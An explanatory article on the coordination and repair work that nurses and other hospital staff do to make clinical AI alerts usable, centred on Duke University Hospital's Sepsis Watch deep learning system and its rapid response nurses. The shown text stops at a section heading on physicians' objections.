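# How nurses and other hospital staff keep clinical AI systems working

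## Sepsis alerts, coordination work and safety barriers

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in past patients' records and applies them to current patients. In hospitals it mostly produces scores, alerts and schedules. Before a score can change a patient's care, someone has to notice it, compare it with the patient's condition, work out which clinician can act on it and reach that clinician when they can listen. Nurses do much of this work, and clerks and schedulers do some. Researchers have studied this work most closely around sepsis alerts, above all at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which used a deep learning system called Sepsis Watch. Understanding these cases requires some medicine, some sociology of work and a few terms from safety research.

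### Sepsis and the alerts for it

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can develop within hours. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an ethnographic study of Duke's preparations for Sepsis Watch, cites figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of about 1.5 million cases and 250,000 deaths a year in the United States. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis.

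No single test confirms sepsis. Its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, also occur in many milder illnesses. Physicians can culture a blood sample to look for the underlying infection, but the laboratory updates the results only at 24 and 48 hours, and they are not always reliable. An emergency physician whom Elish interviewed contrasted sepsis with a broken bone, which anyone can see on an X-ray. Another clinician said the diagnosis often comes down to "gut instinct".

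Treatment is simpler, and hospitals have standardised it as a sepsis bundle, a timed set of tests and treatments. US hospitals report their compliance with one such bundle, SEP-1, to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Within three hours staff must measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and start broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with very low blood pressure or very high lactate also need a large volume of intravenous fluid. Within six hours staff must repeat the lactate test if the first result was high, and give drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids have not restored it. A case counts as compliant only if staff completed every step that applied. The clock can start as soon as the entries in the record meet the criteria for severe sepsis, so a hospital may lose much of its three hours before anyone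 suspects sepsis.

This explains the appeal of software that reads the electronic health record (EHR) and recalculates each patient's risk as new results come in. One physician told Elish that the interest in sepsis came from both the duty to save lives and "the brick and mortar bottom line". But if clinicians treat early and the patient does not have sepsis, the antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can do harm.

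The software's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition. If software flags 100 patients and 20 of them have or develop sepsis, its PPV is 20%, and the other 80 flags are wrong. The same software has a lower PPV when the condition is rarer among the patients screened. For example, a program might catch 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag 10% of other patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it produces 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, a PPV of 47%. If only 20 of the 1,000 have sepsis, it produces 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, a PPV of 14%.

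Staff who get many false or unhelpful alerts tend to start dismissing them, which is called alert fatigue. Nurses at Duke dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier, cruder system that looked for patients at risk of cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care or death. The figure is a sign of alert fatigue but not an exact measure, because some of the dismissals were presumably right. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alerts, but the software then misses more of the patients it is meant to find. Another option is to put a person between the software and the physician. The sociologists' terms describe that person's work.

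### Articulation, invisible work and repair

In the 1980s, the American sociologist Anselm Strauss and three colleagues studied hospitals and found that a patient's care involves several types of work at once: clinical safety work, machine work, comfort work, "sentimental" work and body work. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) used the term articulation work for fitting together tasks, sequences of tasks and whole lines of work so that the main work keeps flowing. He called it explicit articulation when people hold a post for it, but others do it without the title, such as the secretaries on research projects. He also observed that articulation work becomes "painfully explicit" when an unexpected event forces changes in resources, the division of labour or supervision. A new alerting system can easily force changes in all three.

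Strauss and his colleagues said little about how people do articulation work from hour to hour. In *Institutionalising emergent organisation in health and social care*, Allen (2019) returned to her observations from shadowing 40 hospital nurses in Wales and identified three kinds of articulation. Temporal articulation means getting things done in the right order, as when a ward coordinator telephones the therapists early so that their assessments do not delay Thursday's discharges. Material articulation means securing supplies, as when a coordinator checks with the pharmacist that an intravenous drug will last through a holiday weekend. Integrative articulation means connecting decisions that different people have made separately. In Allen's example, one doctor had advised on a dextrose (sugar) infusion and on monitoring the patient's blood glucose. Another team then decided that the patient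 could eat and drink. A nurse realised that this decision might have made the doctor's advice out of date, and telephoned to check.

Calls of this sort are easy to overlook because a call that prevents a mistake leaves no finished object. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) argues that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People infer work from indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count is open to negotiation. Invisible work is work that an organisation depends on but does not describe, count or reward. In the 1990s, American hospitals commonly included the cost of nursing in the room price, and nursing researchers responded with a standard list of nursing interventions that a hospital could code and cost. Invisible work overlaps with articulation work, but they are not the same. Everyone can see the articulation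 work of a paid discharge coordinator, and a nurse who calms a frightened patient may be doing invisible work without coordinating anything.

Repair is a related idea. In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson proposed that scholars of technology start from breakdown and decay as the normal condition of things, and ask who keeps systems going in spite of it. He counts restoring relationships and shared meanings as repair, as well as mending devices. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala take the same broad view in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*. One of their examples is a cancer registry, where repairing data means filling in missing details and maintaining the ad hoc arrangements between the institutions that produce the data. They add that repair can either return people to their old way of working or leave them with a new one.

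Jackson called repair a form of articulation work "and vice versa", so any line between the two is a matter of convenience, but it is still useful. Patients with kidney failure from clinics in five Swedish hospitals did their dialysis at home, and a tablet sent their weight and blood pressure to the clinic. Each day a nurse read the figures and told the physician when something looked wrong. This was articulation work because the nurse brought the patient's data to the physician's attention at the right moment. Sometimes a patient's figures did not arrive, and the nurse telephoned to find out why. This was repair work because the nurse was restoring information that the new routine depended on.

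### The same work around other digital systems

*"More" work for nurses* (Frennert, Petersson and Erlingsdottir, 2023) covers three Swedish eHealth applications, including the one in the dialysis clinics, and describes none of them as AI. The other two were a web application that patients with heart disease used to report their condition from home and a digital entry point to primary care. The team interviewed 75 people, 47 of them nurses, and spent several days observing primary care centres.

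The applications created much of the work the nurses described. Patients who wanted an appointment rated their pain as ten out of ten, and the nurses had to find out how ill they really were. The applications did not pass their data to the EHR, so nurses copied, summarised and edited it by hand. Patients with technical problems called the nurses instead of the developers, who offered support. At most of the primary care centres, the digital requests came on top of the telephone queue. One nurse said she had to send some reply within half an hour while the telephone kept ringing.

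At one centre, however, so many patients used the application that managers could assign nurses only to digital requests, and those nurses reported less stress and some time saved. This suggests that part of the burden came from having the same staff run two systems side by side. The size of the burden is unclear because Frennert and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not measure hours. The companies behind the applications also supplied the contacts at the clinics, though any resulting bias would probably favour the applications.

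Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar work across a broader range of technology in their review, *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience*. They use the term "invisible digital articulation work" for what nurses do, often without recognition, to connect fragmented digital systems with clinical realities and patients' needs. Their examples include reconciling information across platforms and completing documentation after the event because a system requires it. In the one quantitative study they included, observers counted 2,871 interruptions to nurses' EHR work over 145 shifts, or about 20 a shift.

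The review is based on limited evidence, and it calls its own model provisional. It screened 1,982 records and kept 13 sources, partly for their conceptual richness, and several of the 13 were themselves reviews. The sources mostly concern EHRs, telehealth and virtual care, so they are better evidence that digital systems in general make extra work for nurses than they are for any claim about AI in particular. With a predictive alert, someone must judge whether the prediction is right, a task that a video consultation does not add.

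### How a hazard analysis can miss a barrier

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, the work as designers and managers describe it, from work-as-done, the work as staff carry it out. *Organizing work in local service implementation* (Krone-Hjertstrøm, Norbye and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study that did not involve AI, shows how much the two can differ. The government required every municipality to open a small acute ward for patients who would otherwise go to hospital. Under its guidelines, nurses were to be present around the clock and assess patients after admission. The researchers spent about 250 hours at one emergency clinic that took on such a ward, two to three hours from the nearest hospital. The nurses there also ran the emergency telephone line, assisted the doctor with outpatients and wrote the new ward's checklists and routines. One nurse said they depended on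 having "plans B, C and D as well as plan A".

Work-as-done is not always better than work-as-imagined. When rough weather threatened to cut off the area, one nurse closed the ward because she thought keeping it open was irresponsible, but the doctor thought it was irresponsible to close the ward and reopened it.

A safety barrier is anything that stops an error or hazard from reaching the patient, or limits the harm if it does. Examples include a connector that will not fit the wrong tube and a rule that two nurses check certain drugs. The nurse who telephoned about the dextrose infusion may also have acted as a barrier, but one caught error is not enough to show that this kind of work is a safety barrier in the stricter sense. Many safety researchers would still expect it to protect patients. Allen cites Erik Hollnagel, who argued that some systems are too complex for rules and controls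 alone to keep safe, and that their safety depends on people adapting their work to the conditions they meet.

In a hazard analysis, a team lists the steps of a process, asks what could go wrong at each step and how bad that would be, and identifies the barriers that would catch the error. The team usually starts from a flowchart or written procedure, which describes work-as-imagined. Novak and Lorenzi (2008), in *Barcode Medication Administration*, noted that articulation work "remains largely invisible in process flowcharts". A check missing from the flowchart will also be missing from the list of barriers, unless someone on the team knows about it. Incident reports are unlikely to reveal these checks, because staff file reports when something has gone wrong, and an error that a nurse caught early may leave nothing to report.

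In an invented example, software flags 100 patients in a month, 20 of whom have sepsis. The flowchart shows the software raising an alert and a physician assessing the patient. In practice, a nurse first reads all 100 records and telephones the physician about 38 patients, 19 of whom have sepsis. Because half the calls are right, the physicians take them seriously. A team working from the flowchart sees physicians responding well, credits the software and rates alert fatigue as a minor hazard. It also overlooks a hazard that the nurse's check introduced, since the nurse didn't call about one patient who had sepsis. If the hospital then moves the nurse to other duties and sends the alerts straight to the physicians, they will receive 100 alerts a month, 80 of them false, even though the flowchart hasn't changed.

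## Sepsis Watch as Duke designed it

### Duke's earlier alert

Duke had already tried a direct alert, which software shows to the treating clinician with no one in between. The alert used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a British system for spotting hospital patients who are getting worse. NEWS compares a handful of measurements, such as pulse and temperature, with their normal ranges and combines the results into one score. When a patient's score reached a set level, Duke's EHR alerted the patient's nurse.

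Nurses cancelled most of these alerts, but Duke's researchers have published two different figures for the share cancelled. *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (Futoma, Hariharan and Heller, 2017) gives the 63.4% cited earlier. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) gives 86%, and adds that a pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients. It cites the original evaluation of the alert, *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert* (Bedoya, Clement and colleagues, 2019), for the 86%, but the abstract of that evaluation contains neither percentage. Both figures are shares of alerts, so one patient with 100 pop-ups counts as much as 100 patients with one each. They may cover different periods or wards, since the 63.4% comes from undated "previous measurements".

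The evaluation suggests why nurses cancelled so many alerts. It compared 42,402 patients from the year before the alert with 42,920 from a year after it, at an academic hospital and a community hospital. The software issued 175,357 alerts. An event the score was supposed to predict followed within 12 hours of only 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital. The rate of death or transfer to intensive care did not measurably change at either. Bedoya and colleagues concluded that frontline nurses "generally ignored" the score. Some alerts that no event followed may still have deserved a closer look, but a nurse who cancelled nearly all alerts would seldom have missed an event in the next 12 hours.

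### The problem the team chose

Duke clinicians proposed a new sepsis project in October 2015, and work began in April 2016. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the project. Inventors of the model helped write it, and Duke has licensed the model to a company, so the paper is better evidence of what the team intended than of how well the project worked.

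Duke's compliance with SEP-1 was poor. Patients often received individual items of the bundle, but staff often missed the follow-up items at three and six hours. Clinicians therefore blamed most treatment failures on poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, and one physician urged the team to "think beyond detection". Most of the application's functions monitored patients and tracked their treatment. The team started with the emergency department (ED) because 55% of the hospital's sepsis cases arose within 12 hours of a patient's arrival there.

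### From the record to the telephone call

Sepsis Watch collected new data from the EHR every five minutes. Nurses verified these data. The software had no direct feed from bedside monitors, so it could not use a blood pressure reading until the reading was in the EHR.

A deep learning model estimated each patient's risk of sepsis once an hour. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the model, which the team developed on 51,697 Duke admissions using vital signs, laboratory results, drugs given and background such as age and previous illnesses. Staff take measurements at irregular times, so a statistical method called a Gaussian process first estimated each measurement at every hour and how uncertain that estimate was. A recurrent neural network, a kind of deep learning model suited to sequences, then processed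 the hourly values in order and produced a score between 0 and 1. The team left the Gaussian process out of the first live version. This saved engineering work and reduced accuracy only slightly.

The network also received a record of which tests staff had recently done, because clinicians order many tests only when they suspect a problem. The risk score therefore partly reflected clinicians' existing suspicions.

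Separately, the software checked every five minutes whether each patient already met a fixed definition of sepsis. This check used no machine learning. In the 2017 version, the definition required at least two abnormal signs from a standard list of four, a blood culture, and at least one laboratory result that pointed to early organ failure. Since it required a blood culture, someone must already have suspected an infection in any patient who met it.

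A rapid response team (RRT) nurse saw the results on a tablet. RRT nurses have critical care experience and respond across the hospital to patients who may be deteriorating. Those in the pilot came from the cardiac intensive care unit, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's (DIHI's) *Sepsis Watch™*, an account by one of the leaders of the launch. DIHI developed the system with Duke's clinicians. Each patient had a card on the tablet. A black card meant the patient met the definition of sepsis, and a red card meant the model put the risk above 60%. Both appeared at the top of a page called Triage.

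The nurse called the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient in the ED, about every black or red card. If the physician decided the patient did not need treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to the Screened page. Cards for patients who needed further evaluation went to the Monitoring page. If the physician confirmed the patient needed treatment, the nurse moved the card to the Treatment page, which tracked the bundle items due at three and six hours. The nurse also wrote a note in the EHR so the physician who admitted the patient to a ward could complete any remaining bundle items.

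### Who could diagnose sepsis

Only the attending physician, not the RRT nurse, could make the final diagnosis and decide to start treatment. ED staff carried out all the tests and treatments. For strokes and one type of heart attack, specialised teams manage patients alongside ED staff. The Sepsis Watch team did not want that arrangement for sepsis, so it avoided the phrase "code sepsis". It also worked with regulatory officials to make sure the software qualified as decision support, not a diagnostic device.

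An earlier version of Duke's work-as-imagined gave the nurse more to do. Shortly before the launch, Sendak, Bedoya and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Leveraging Deep Learning and Rapid Response Team Nurses to Improve Sepsis Management* that RRT nurses had instructions to review the patient's record, examine the patient and talk to the nurses and physicians in charge. They also planned to shift more and more tasks from ED staff to RRT nurses over two three-month phases. In both later accounts, the nurse works by telephone and ED staff keep the clinical tasks. *The Human Body is a Black Box* describes reading the record before a call as a step that the designers had not specified, although the 2018 instructions included it. The team may have dropped the step when it settled on telephone calls, or the later paper may be wrong.

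### Why Duke put a nurse in between

The team decided that a nurse should screen the alerts and telephone the physician, mainly because the NEWS alert had failed. They concluded that staff with alert fatigue might be the wrong people to receive more alerts. Earlier research had also found that rapid response teams shortened the time to resuscitation and improved the delivery of sepsis bundles.

The NEWS alerts had also gone to nurses, but as pop-ups that interrupted the nurse caring for the patient, who could cancel them. Sepsis Watch gave a list of patients to a nurse from outside the ED, who had to telephone about them and was responsible for following up on their treatment.

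Duke's written protocol, however, did not have the nurse filter alerts. It required a call about every red or black card, so the physician would still hear about every false alarm. In the invented example of 100 flagged patients, the nurse made about 38 calls, but the protocol would have required 100. The protocol relied on the threshold to limit the number of alerts, and on a conversation with a colleague being harder to dismiss than a pop-up.

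Duke has since used a similar arrangement for other patients. In May 2025 it introduced software at Duke University Hospital that monitors adults on intermediate care units for deterioration. DIHI reports that the software's notifications go to the charge nurse of a patient response team.

### How many calls would be false alarms

Clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who had or developed sepsis, and were willing to accept a model that could not explain its scores. At the 60% threshold, the PPV was 20%. Scores above the threshold therefore overstated the risk of sepsis on average, because accurate probabilities would have given a PPV of at least 60%.

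One likely reason is that sepsis was much rarer in the ED than in the data used to develop the model. About 21% of admissions in the development data involved sepsis, compared with 6.5% of the adults who came to the ED between March and August 2018. The first version of the model had achieved a PPV of 64% on past inpatient data, but the two PPVs come from different versions of the model as well as different patients.

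The team also agreed that one nurse should receive no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. In tests before the launch, an average of about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk.

If the PPV of 20% applies to those 7 high-risk patients a day, and the nurse makes one call about each, then about 10 of the 49 calls a week concern a patient who has or will develop sepsis, and the other 39 are false alarms. In an hour with the maximum of four alerts, the nurse could expect about one real case.

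This calculation assumes that the PPV held up in live use, that it counted patients rather than hourly scores, and that the 7 patients did not overlap with the 14. A call counts as correct if the patient met the software's definition of sepsis, which a physician might dispute. Duke's fact sheet for clinicians allows four hours for sepsis to develop, while DIHI allows 36, and a longer period would make more calls count as correct.

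Across all 21 of the day's calls, the share that concerned a real case would be higher, at 73% (15.4 calls), if all 14 patients who met the criteria had sepsis. But physicians would often learn less from the 14 calls about black cards, because those patients had already had blood cultures. Some of the 14 may also have left the ED by the time of the call. Between March and August 2018, about 14 adults a day who had come through the ED developed sepsis, but only about half of them did so while still there.

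### Three months of testing and a month of meetings

From August 2018, Sepsis Watch ran for three months on live data without sending alerts to frontline staff. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check the threshold. They had instructions to contact the care team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help.

RRT nurses then trained in person. The training covered the criteria and treatment for sepsis, although all of the nurses already worked in critical care. They also practised on a copy of the application filled with invented patients. In the first two weeks after the launch, DIHI staff also trained nurses one at a time during their shifts.

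The team planned the telephone calls as carefully as the software. RRT nurses had had little contact with emergency physicians, and now they would be phoning them several times a day. In the four weeks before the launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the two groups. Leaders of the RRT nurses, ED nurses, emergency physicians and ward physicians met weekly. The statisticians and developers mostly stayed away, and clinicians who had helped with the design promoted the system to their colleagues as home-grown. Nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations or messages.

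Sepsis Watch launched at noon on 5 November 2018. The first user was an RRT nurse who had helped design it. The nurse's tablet held a map of the ED and contact details for its clinicians. The physicians never saw the application and dealt with it only through the nurse's phone calls. The ED's medical director had told them to expect these calls, but awareness was low in the first few weeks, and the ED's medical and nursing directors had to publicise the calls again.

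Duke estimated the project's staff time at about 8,000 hours, roughly four people working full-time for a year. This excludes time from the graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows who contributed. The hospital also created a full-time post for working with frontline staff and the many departments that the new workflow affected, a kind of work Strauss called explicit articulation.

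### The nurse's time

The RRT nurses had no such post. They used Sepsis Watch alongside their other duties across the hospital and handed over the tablet at the end of each 12-hour shift. The designers knew that these nurses moved around and often had to drop one task for a more urgent one, so they made the application work on tablets and phones. DIHI described the aim as an "effective yet minimally burdensome" workflow.

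The plan therefore assumed that nurses could make the calls between emergencies. The ceiling of four alerts an hour limited how often high-risk alerts arrived, but the workload also depended on how long each patient took. If reading the card, reaching the physician and recording the result took 10 minutes, which is only a guess, 21 patients a day would take three and a half hours, or an hour and three-quarters per shift. Four alerts in an hour would take 40 minutes. Following up treatment at three and six hours would add to these times. A mobile application also would not help a nurse who was at the bedside of a patient in cardiac arrest when a red card appeared.

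*Real-World Integration* lists the eight measures that the committee overseeing the pilot chose for its weekly reports. Four covered the number and flow of patients, and the other four covered compliance with the bundle. None measured the hours nurses spent on Sepsis Watch or the other work they put off to do it. The closest measure was the median time a patient stayed on the Triage page. That time would rise when the nurse was busy elsewhere, but also when a physician was slow to answer the phone.

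## What Duke's rapid response nurses did to make the alerts usable

While a card waited on the Triage page, the RRT nurse was often working on that patient's case outside the application. Nurses read the patient's EHR before they telephoned anyone. They also waited for test results, grouped patients from the same part of the ED to handle together, and planned how to begin the conversation. Duke's protocol covered little of this work, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews.

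### The interviews and observations

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, started fieldwork at Duke before the launch. Her paper *The Stakes of Uncertainty* draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the ED and the cardiac intensive care unit. No nurse had yet made a Sepsis Watch call, so the paper records what people expected. Physicians worried that nurses would have to interpret the tool without being trained to. A nurse told Elish, "Your numbers are only as good as the one who's interpreting them." One physician said many doctors feared that machine learning would threaten their autonomy.

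Elish continued her fieldwork after the launch. Sendak and colleagues, including Elish, report 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. These totals probably include the earlier fieldwork. If they do, about half of the observation took place before anyone used the system on patients, and the observation after launch may have lasted little longer than one of the nurses' 12-hour shifts.

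In their 2020 report *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins argued that Sepsis Watch broke social arrangements in the hospital, and that the RRT nurses did most of the repair work.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) gives the most detailed evidence about the calls. Sandhu interviewed eight rapid response team nurses and seven attending physicians from the emergency department in the first half of 2019, a few months after the launch. The interviews averaged 35 minutes, and leaders of the two groups invited the participants. Three of the nurses and one of the physicians had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, which Sandhu acknowledges could have made the findings more favourable. This difference in involvement may also partly explain why the nurses mostly liked the system while the physicians were less enthusiastic.

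These studies all concern one hospital, and their authors overlap. Five of the model's named inventors co-wrote Sandhu's paper. Elish had independent funding but published with the developers, and she and Sandhu both co-wrote *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. When two of these papers agree, the second therefore adds less evidence than a study by an outside team would. Neither Sandhu nor Sendak and colleagues counted how often nurses used each practice. The developers' involvement matters less for the unflattering findings, because a team has little reason to invent steps that its own design left out or complaints about its own calls.

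### Vetting the flags

One nurse told Sandhu that reading a chart meant looking up why the patient had come to the ED and what illnesses they had had before, then going through the laboratory values, vital signs and medications. Notes by ED staff helped most. A note might show that the physician had already considered an infection, or had another explanation for a fast pulse.

The application displayed some of the key sepsis measurements, such as lactate and white blood cell count, but nurses still wanted the chart. Some were more comfortable with the chart than with the application, and combined information from both.

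Nurses usually assess people in person, but the RRT nurses assessed ED patients from a screen elsewhere in the hospital. Sendak and colleagues write that the nurses became experts at evaluating sepsis remotely, and that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted, but they give no figures for either claim. The nurses Sandhu interviewed thought the job required clinical judgment, critical care experience and knowledge of sepsis, since a nurse who didn't know the condition might rely too heavily on the model. One disagreed about critical care experience and thought a good background in general medicine would be enough.

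Nurses vetting an alert often waited for more information before calling. The record of a patient who has just arrived may contain little more than one set of vital signs, and nurses told Sandhu they felt uncomfortable judging a high-risk patient on so little.

Waiting was understandable, but it reduced the head start that the model was meant to give clinicians. The model looked four hours ahead, and according to Sandhu it predicted well even in the first hour after a patient reached the ED. If sepsis was four hours away, a nurse who waited an hour for laboratory results lost a quarter of the warning time. If the patient already met the criteria, the SEP-1 clock might also be running. Sandhu describes these delays as "human-made" and recommends that later versions of the programme address them through training or a different workflow. Waiting may also have spared physicians some false alarms,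 if the new results were reassuring or the next hourly score was lower. Sandhu did not measure either effect.

In the first months, the nurses' vetting seems mainly to have changed when they called and what they said. Sandhu writes that the nurses reduced alarm fatigue by "screening the patients first", but the original protocol required a call about every red or black card, and neither Sandhu nor Sendak and colleagues describe a nurse who decided alone that a red card needed no call.

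### Translating a colour into a case

Physicians asked why the application had flagged a patient, but it did not give reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, told WIRED for *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. A nurse in Sandhu's study had only the colour of the card to offer when physicians asked why Sepsis Watch had rated a patient who did not look septic as high risk.

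Duke warned clinicians in a one-page fact sheet that the model gave no rationale for high scores, and it expected them to combine the score with other clinical information. The physicians never saw the application, so the nurses did much of this work.

The nurses could not explain why the model had flagged a patient, but after reading the chart they could say what made sepsis plausible in that patient. Sendak and colleagues concluded that a clinical decision needs a justification even though a model's output does not have to be explainable, and that getting from the output to a justified decision takes "significant labor".

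The evidence a nurse found in the chart was not necessarily what had triggered the model's flag. WIRED describes the nurses as reading charts so they could defend the algorithm's warnings. Fever and a fast pulse are common in the ED, so anyone who searches a patient's record there for signs of infection has a good chance of finding some. About four in five high-risk flags were false in Duke's tests, and a well-prepared case for sepsis could have made a false flag more convincing. A nurse could also have read the chart with an open mind and told the physician that nothing in it supported the flag. The interviews do not show which happened more often.

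Physicians also had to understand that a red card was a forecast. Some saw a patient with stable vital signs and concluded there was nothing to treat. The point was to act before the patient became unstable, which one nurse called the "biggest piece people don't get". It was hard to convince a physician of this over the telephone when the patient beside them looked well.

Staff had no official explanation of the scores, so they made up their own. Elish found a nurse who believed that the software looked for keywords in the record, which it did not. A nurse's mistaken theory could spread easily, because each nurse spoke to several physicians about many patients. A doctor advised colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Mark Sendak, a data scientist and one of the project's leaders, told WIRED that such findings were more concerning than he had expected,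 and his team changed its training and documentation.

### Brokering the call

Physicians usually instruct nurses in a hospital, but these calls reversed that. RRT nurses had to phone senior physicians, most of whom they did not know, and raise a possible diagnosis in those physicians' own patients. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao quotes one nurse's reaction to the plan: "Are you kidding me?" The head nurses held pizza parties to build enthusiasm and trust among the other nurses.

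The nurses found their own ways to make the calls less unwelcome. They often grouped patients by area of the ED so that one call could cover several of them, and they avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking how the physician was or whether it was a good time to talk. Many told Sandhu that calls went best when the nurse was brief, direct and polite.

Hao describes the grouping differently, saying the nurses made only one call a day, when physicians were least busy. Sandhu's version is more likely to be right, because it comes directly from interviews with the nurses and a single daily call would have made little sense for a condition with a three-hour treatment bundle. Even grouping by area meant that the first patient in a group had to wait until the nurse was ready to call about the others.

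Sociologists use the term emotional labour for managing feelings, one's own and other people's, as part of a job. Sendak and colleagues apply it to how the nurses communicated with physicians. Data & Society says the nurses asked after the physicians' well-being to understand their moods. Asking "How are you?" was polite, and it also helped the nurse judge whether the physician was likely to listen. This resembles the "sentimental" work that Strauss and his colleagues observed, except that the nurses were attending to the feelings of senior colleagues.

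Even polite nurses sometimes struggled to reach or persuade physicians. One nurse said it could take an hour or two to get through if the physician was resuscitating someone at the time. Another found it hard to press a concern with physicians who did not know the RRT nurses or what they did. This nurse said telling such a physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well", though it might have been different if they had worked together in the ED.

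When a physician was not worried about sepsis, the nurses generally accepted the answer. "I don't try to argue with them," one said, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a computer screen. This fitted Duke's rule that only the attending physician could make the diagnosis, and it was reasonable given how many flags were false. But it also meant that a nurse with good grounds for concern would probably not push very hard. Sandhu suggests that the nurses did hold physicians to account for completing the bundle. Once a physician had agreed that a patient needed treatment for sepsis, a nurse could ask about a missing blood test without challenging the physician's judgment.

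Elish and Watkins wanted hospitals and developers to value this work more. In a passage that Data & Society quotes, they argue that people in AI value invention and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", while the everyday work that makes AI function becomes invisible. Royer (2020), in a summary of the report that is also titled *Repairing Innovation*, adds that, given the findings, the nurses should be properly compensated for their new expertise.

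The nurses' work at Duke was partly visible. The committee's weekly measures left out their time, and they read charts outside the application. But *Real-World Integration* lists Sarro and several other nurses as authors.

Many of the nurses also liked the role. One described it to Sandhu as a "totally new job title", and several enjoyed the detective work. Another preferred it to "walking around the unit" turning and cleaning patients, which suggests that Sepsis Watch relieved at least some nurses of bedside tasks for part of a shift, even though they had to combine it with other duties. But some nurses must not have wanted the role, because one recommended that Duke recruit volunteers instead of making the work mandatory.

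### One call, from flag to treatment

The following case combines a sample call that one nurse described to Sandhu with the steps of Duke's protocol. The patient is invented.

A man comes to the ED with a cough. Staff take his vital signs, measure his lactate and give him antibiotics. At its next hourly run, the model estimates his risk of sepsis at above 60%, and a red card appears at the top of the Triage page on the nurse's tablet.

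The nurse opens the patient's EHR and reads about his cough, his medical history and what the ED staff have done so far. If the record were almost empty, the nurse might wait for more results. The nurse also checks whether other flagged patients are in the same part of the ED and whether the physicians there are about to change shifts.

Then the nurse phones the attending physician, gives a name, says the call is from Sepsis Watch and asks how the physician is. The nurse identifies the patient and his room, says that he has come up as high risk, and mentions the cough, the lactate test and the antibiotics. The nurse who described this call to Sandhu included such details to show that it was not a "cold call". The nurse ends by asking, "Are you thinking sepsis?" This leaves the diagnosis to the physician and is easier to answer than whether the software is right.

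If the physician says yes, the RRT nurse moves the card to the Treatment page and looks for gaps in the bundle. Suppose the lactate test and the antibiotics are done, but there is no blood culture. The physician has to find the resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and the ED nurse, who may both be with other patients, and tell them what is needed. The RRT nurse watches for the blood culture to appear in the record and calls the physician or the ED nurse if it does not. If the first lactate result was high, the RRT nurse also watches for the repeat test. Finally, the RRT nurse writes the EHR note for the physician on the ward.

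If the physician says no, the nurse moves the card to the Screened page. The man stays visible in the application.

The protocol specified the call, the movement of the cards, the follow-up and the note. The nurses worked out when to call, how to start, which facts to mention and how to phrase the question. It is less clear whether the chart review was part of the protocol or something the nurses worked out themselves.

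### How reading the chart became an official step

The instructions from shortly before the launch told RRT nurses to read patients' records, but Sendak and colleagues call this an "ad hoc practice" that the nurses developed themselves. By November 2020 it was a routine part of the programme. In Sandhu's outline of the workflow, the nurse "conducts a chart review and calls the ED attending physician" about each patient with a red or black card.

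The nurses seem to have found that they could not manage without reading charts, and later descriptions of the programme included this step. Some may have read charts from the first day because the original instructions told them to. None of these papers gives a date on which Duke changed the nurses' instructions.

The nurses had ways to tell the people in charge about their experience. Only a small group of RRT nurses used Sepsis Watch at first. After a month, the team presented the nurses' feedback to the committee overseeing the pilot, which led to a few workflow changes. Two months into the pilot, the team launched a second version of the interface in response to feedback. The first version had a "snooze" that hid a patient for 12 hours, and the second apparently removed it so that every patient stayed in view. Sandhu's interviews later led the team to give nurses more space for free-text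 comments, presumably because they had things to record that did not fit the existing categories, and to make the graph of each patient's risk over time less prominent.

The chart review was easy to make official because it fits in a flowchart, between the flag and the call. The nurses also grouped calls, avoided calling at shift changes and asked physicians how they were, but these practices are harder to fit in a flowchart. Sandhu describes them in the findings but not in the outline of the programme. A hospital that copied the outline would know that nurses should read the chart, but would have to discover the other practices for itself. It also could not tell from the outline that nurses may have added the chart review themselves.

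An essay about Sepsis Watch, excerpted in a mailing list post (McNealy, 2020, *Sepsis Watch in Practice*), argues that repair work creates "a new set of practices and possibilities" rather than aiming to recover the status quo. The chart review is a good example, because before Sepsis Watch, RRT nurses had no reason to read the records of ED patients they hadn't been asked to see.

### What the physicians objected to

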